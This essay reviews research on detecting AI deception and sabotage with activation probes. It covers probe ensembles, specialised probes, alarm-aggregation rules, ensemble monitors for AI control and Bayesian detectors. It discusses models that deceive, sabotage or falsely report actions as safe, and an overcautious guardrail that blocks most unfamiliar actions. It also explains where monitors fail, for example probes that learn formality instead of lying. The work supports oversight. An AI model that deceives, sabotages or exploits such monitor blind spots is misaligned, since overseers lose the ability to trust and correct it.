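*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage as well as deception that a model never puts into words. It includes two ensembles of six probes each, placed at layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. In the simpler ensemble, each probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in its layer's activity, rescales it and adds a constant. A positive score means that the transcript probably contains a falsehood. The researchers fit the weights to labelled transcripts and leave the language model unchanged. In the other ensemble, each probe has a hidden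 layer of 256 units, so it can also respond to combinations of signals.

Probing several layers helps if deception is easier to detect at some layers than at others. But all six probes learn from the same labelled transcripts. If the false statements in those transcripts are also more formal than the true ones, probes at every layer may learn to detect formality.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests that probes should differ in what they look for. It compared 2,000 linear probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one (guessing gives 0.5). The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved on the baseline by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved on it by 0.108. The larger figure is a ceiling, because the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results. In tests on synthetic data, however,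 specialised probes often beat the baseline when the kind of deception was known in advance.

The paper also found that the system prompt, the instructions that accompany the text, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, much more than the choice of layer did. If this holds for other models, a developer who wants varied probes may gain more by changing the prompt than by probing more layers.

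The best rule also depends on whether the probes are specialised. Suppose ten probes each look for a different kind of deception, and one of them gives a transcript a 95% chance of being deceptive while the other nine give it 5%. The mean is 14%, which would probably not trigger an investigation, even though the one relevant probe gave 95%. A rule that flags a transcript when any probe raises an alarm would catch this case, but it would also flag every transcript on which any of the ten probes raises a false alarm.

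*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* found in 2026 that a set of different monitors detects misaligned actions better than several copies of one monitor.

### Whether a Bayesian detector would add much

A developer could use a full Bayesian posterior over detectors instead of training a handful and treating them equally. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio lists "confidently wrong predictions" about harm among the main dangers of a superintelligent AI, and proposes tracking many hypotheses to avoid them.

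In the LessWrong discussion of *Bengio's alignment proposal towards a cautious scientist AI*, one commenter argued that a Bayesian treatment is feasible for small detectors but would gain little. Treating a whole language model this way is infeasible, but a developer can leave the model as it is and apply Bayes' rule only to a linear probe that reads it. This is *Bayesian logistic regression*, a standard method that ordinary computers can handle. The commenter thought that very small neural networks were also manageable, and that a small Bayesian detector would probably bring almost all the advantages of making the whole network Bayesian.

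The argument that it would gain little assumes that each training run is roughly a random draw from the posterior, so an ensemble already approximates the Bayesian method. If 100 detectors all give an action almost no chance of causing harm, the posterior average is probably below 3%. (Hoeffding's inequality, which the commenter cites for this step, gives a looser limit of about 12%.)

The assumption is reasonable for the common outcomes of training a neural network, as the experiments on handwritten digits showed, but it can fail for the simplest detectors. If training includes a penalty for large weights, a linear probe has one best setting, and every run reaches it regardless of the random seed. A hundred such probes would all agree, even if the labelled examples left the answer very uncertain. To get a useful ensemble, the developer would have to vary something else, such as the examples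 or the layer. A Bayesian probe would keep the uncertainty without this variation.

There is little direct evidence. Another commenter recalled that Adam Gleave had tried Bayesian logistic regression on one of DeepMind's large language models during an internship in 2021, and that it did not improve on ensembles for the tasks he considered. The paper that Gleave and Irving published from the internship contains no such test. Even if the commenter remembered correctly, the ensembles in that paper were poor at detecting their own errors, so a method that did no better might also have been poor.

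### Rare and unfamiliar cases

The strongest argument for full Bayesian weighting concerns hypotheses with little weight. One reply in the discussion was that a developer with the posterior could decide how plausible a warning must be before it counts, and could lower that threshold when more is at stake.

If failing to close the flood gates is 1,000 times worse than closing them needlessly, the town should close them even when the chance of a flood is only about 0.1%. An exact posterior would always include a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1%, but ten detectors drawn from that posterior would almost certainly miss it. The town would need about 3,000 detectors to have a 95% chance of including it.

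Whether this favours the Bayesian method depends on the size of the detector. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each layer, 3,000 linear probes have about 12 million weights in total, which is very little by current standards. Gleave and Irving also thought that thousands of members might be enough to give good estimates of uncertainty. Large reward models need far more storage. In the interview with Filan, Irving calculated that fine-tuning a fifth of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, produces 28 gigabytes of new weights. Ten versions would take 280 gigabytes, and 3,000 would take 84,000. A huge ensemble is therefore practical for small detectors, but Bayesian inference is also easiest for those.

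The commenter who favoured ensembles also objected that some hypotheses with little weight predict harm in almost every unfamiliar situation. One example is "there is harm whenever a human would not understand what is going on". A system that acted on such hypotheses would block nearly everything new, like the guardrail with a very small α. Another participant thought it acceptable for early systems to freeze now and then, since they could still do useful work such as designing safer successors. But this participant expected programmers to respond by turning down the caution until the system became useful, which would remove the protection.

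On unfamiliar inputs, the posterior also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose every labelled lie is formal and every labelled true statement is informal. A Bayesian probe could give weight to both detectors of lying and detectors of formality, which would make it uncertain about an informal lie. But if the prior strongly favours detectors of formality, perhaps because formality is easier to read from the network's activity, the probe will confidently classify the informal lie as true. An ensemble whose training is biased the same way will make the same mistake.

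A participant in the discussion raised a more basic difficulty. A model may be confident that an action is safe because it knows something that people don't, or it may be falsely reporting that the action is safe. If people can label only the cases they understand, both kinds of model can fit all the labels, just as the guardrail's theories about harm and about reports of harm could. This is a version of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. A Bayesian detector can help if it shows that the labels don't distinguish the two, because the developer then knows which further cases to investigate. Telling them apart still requires new evidence, such as a case where someone can independently find out whether the action was safe.
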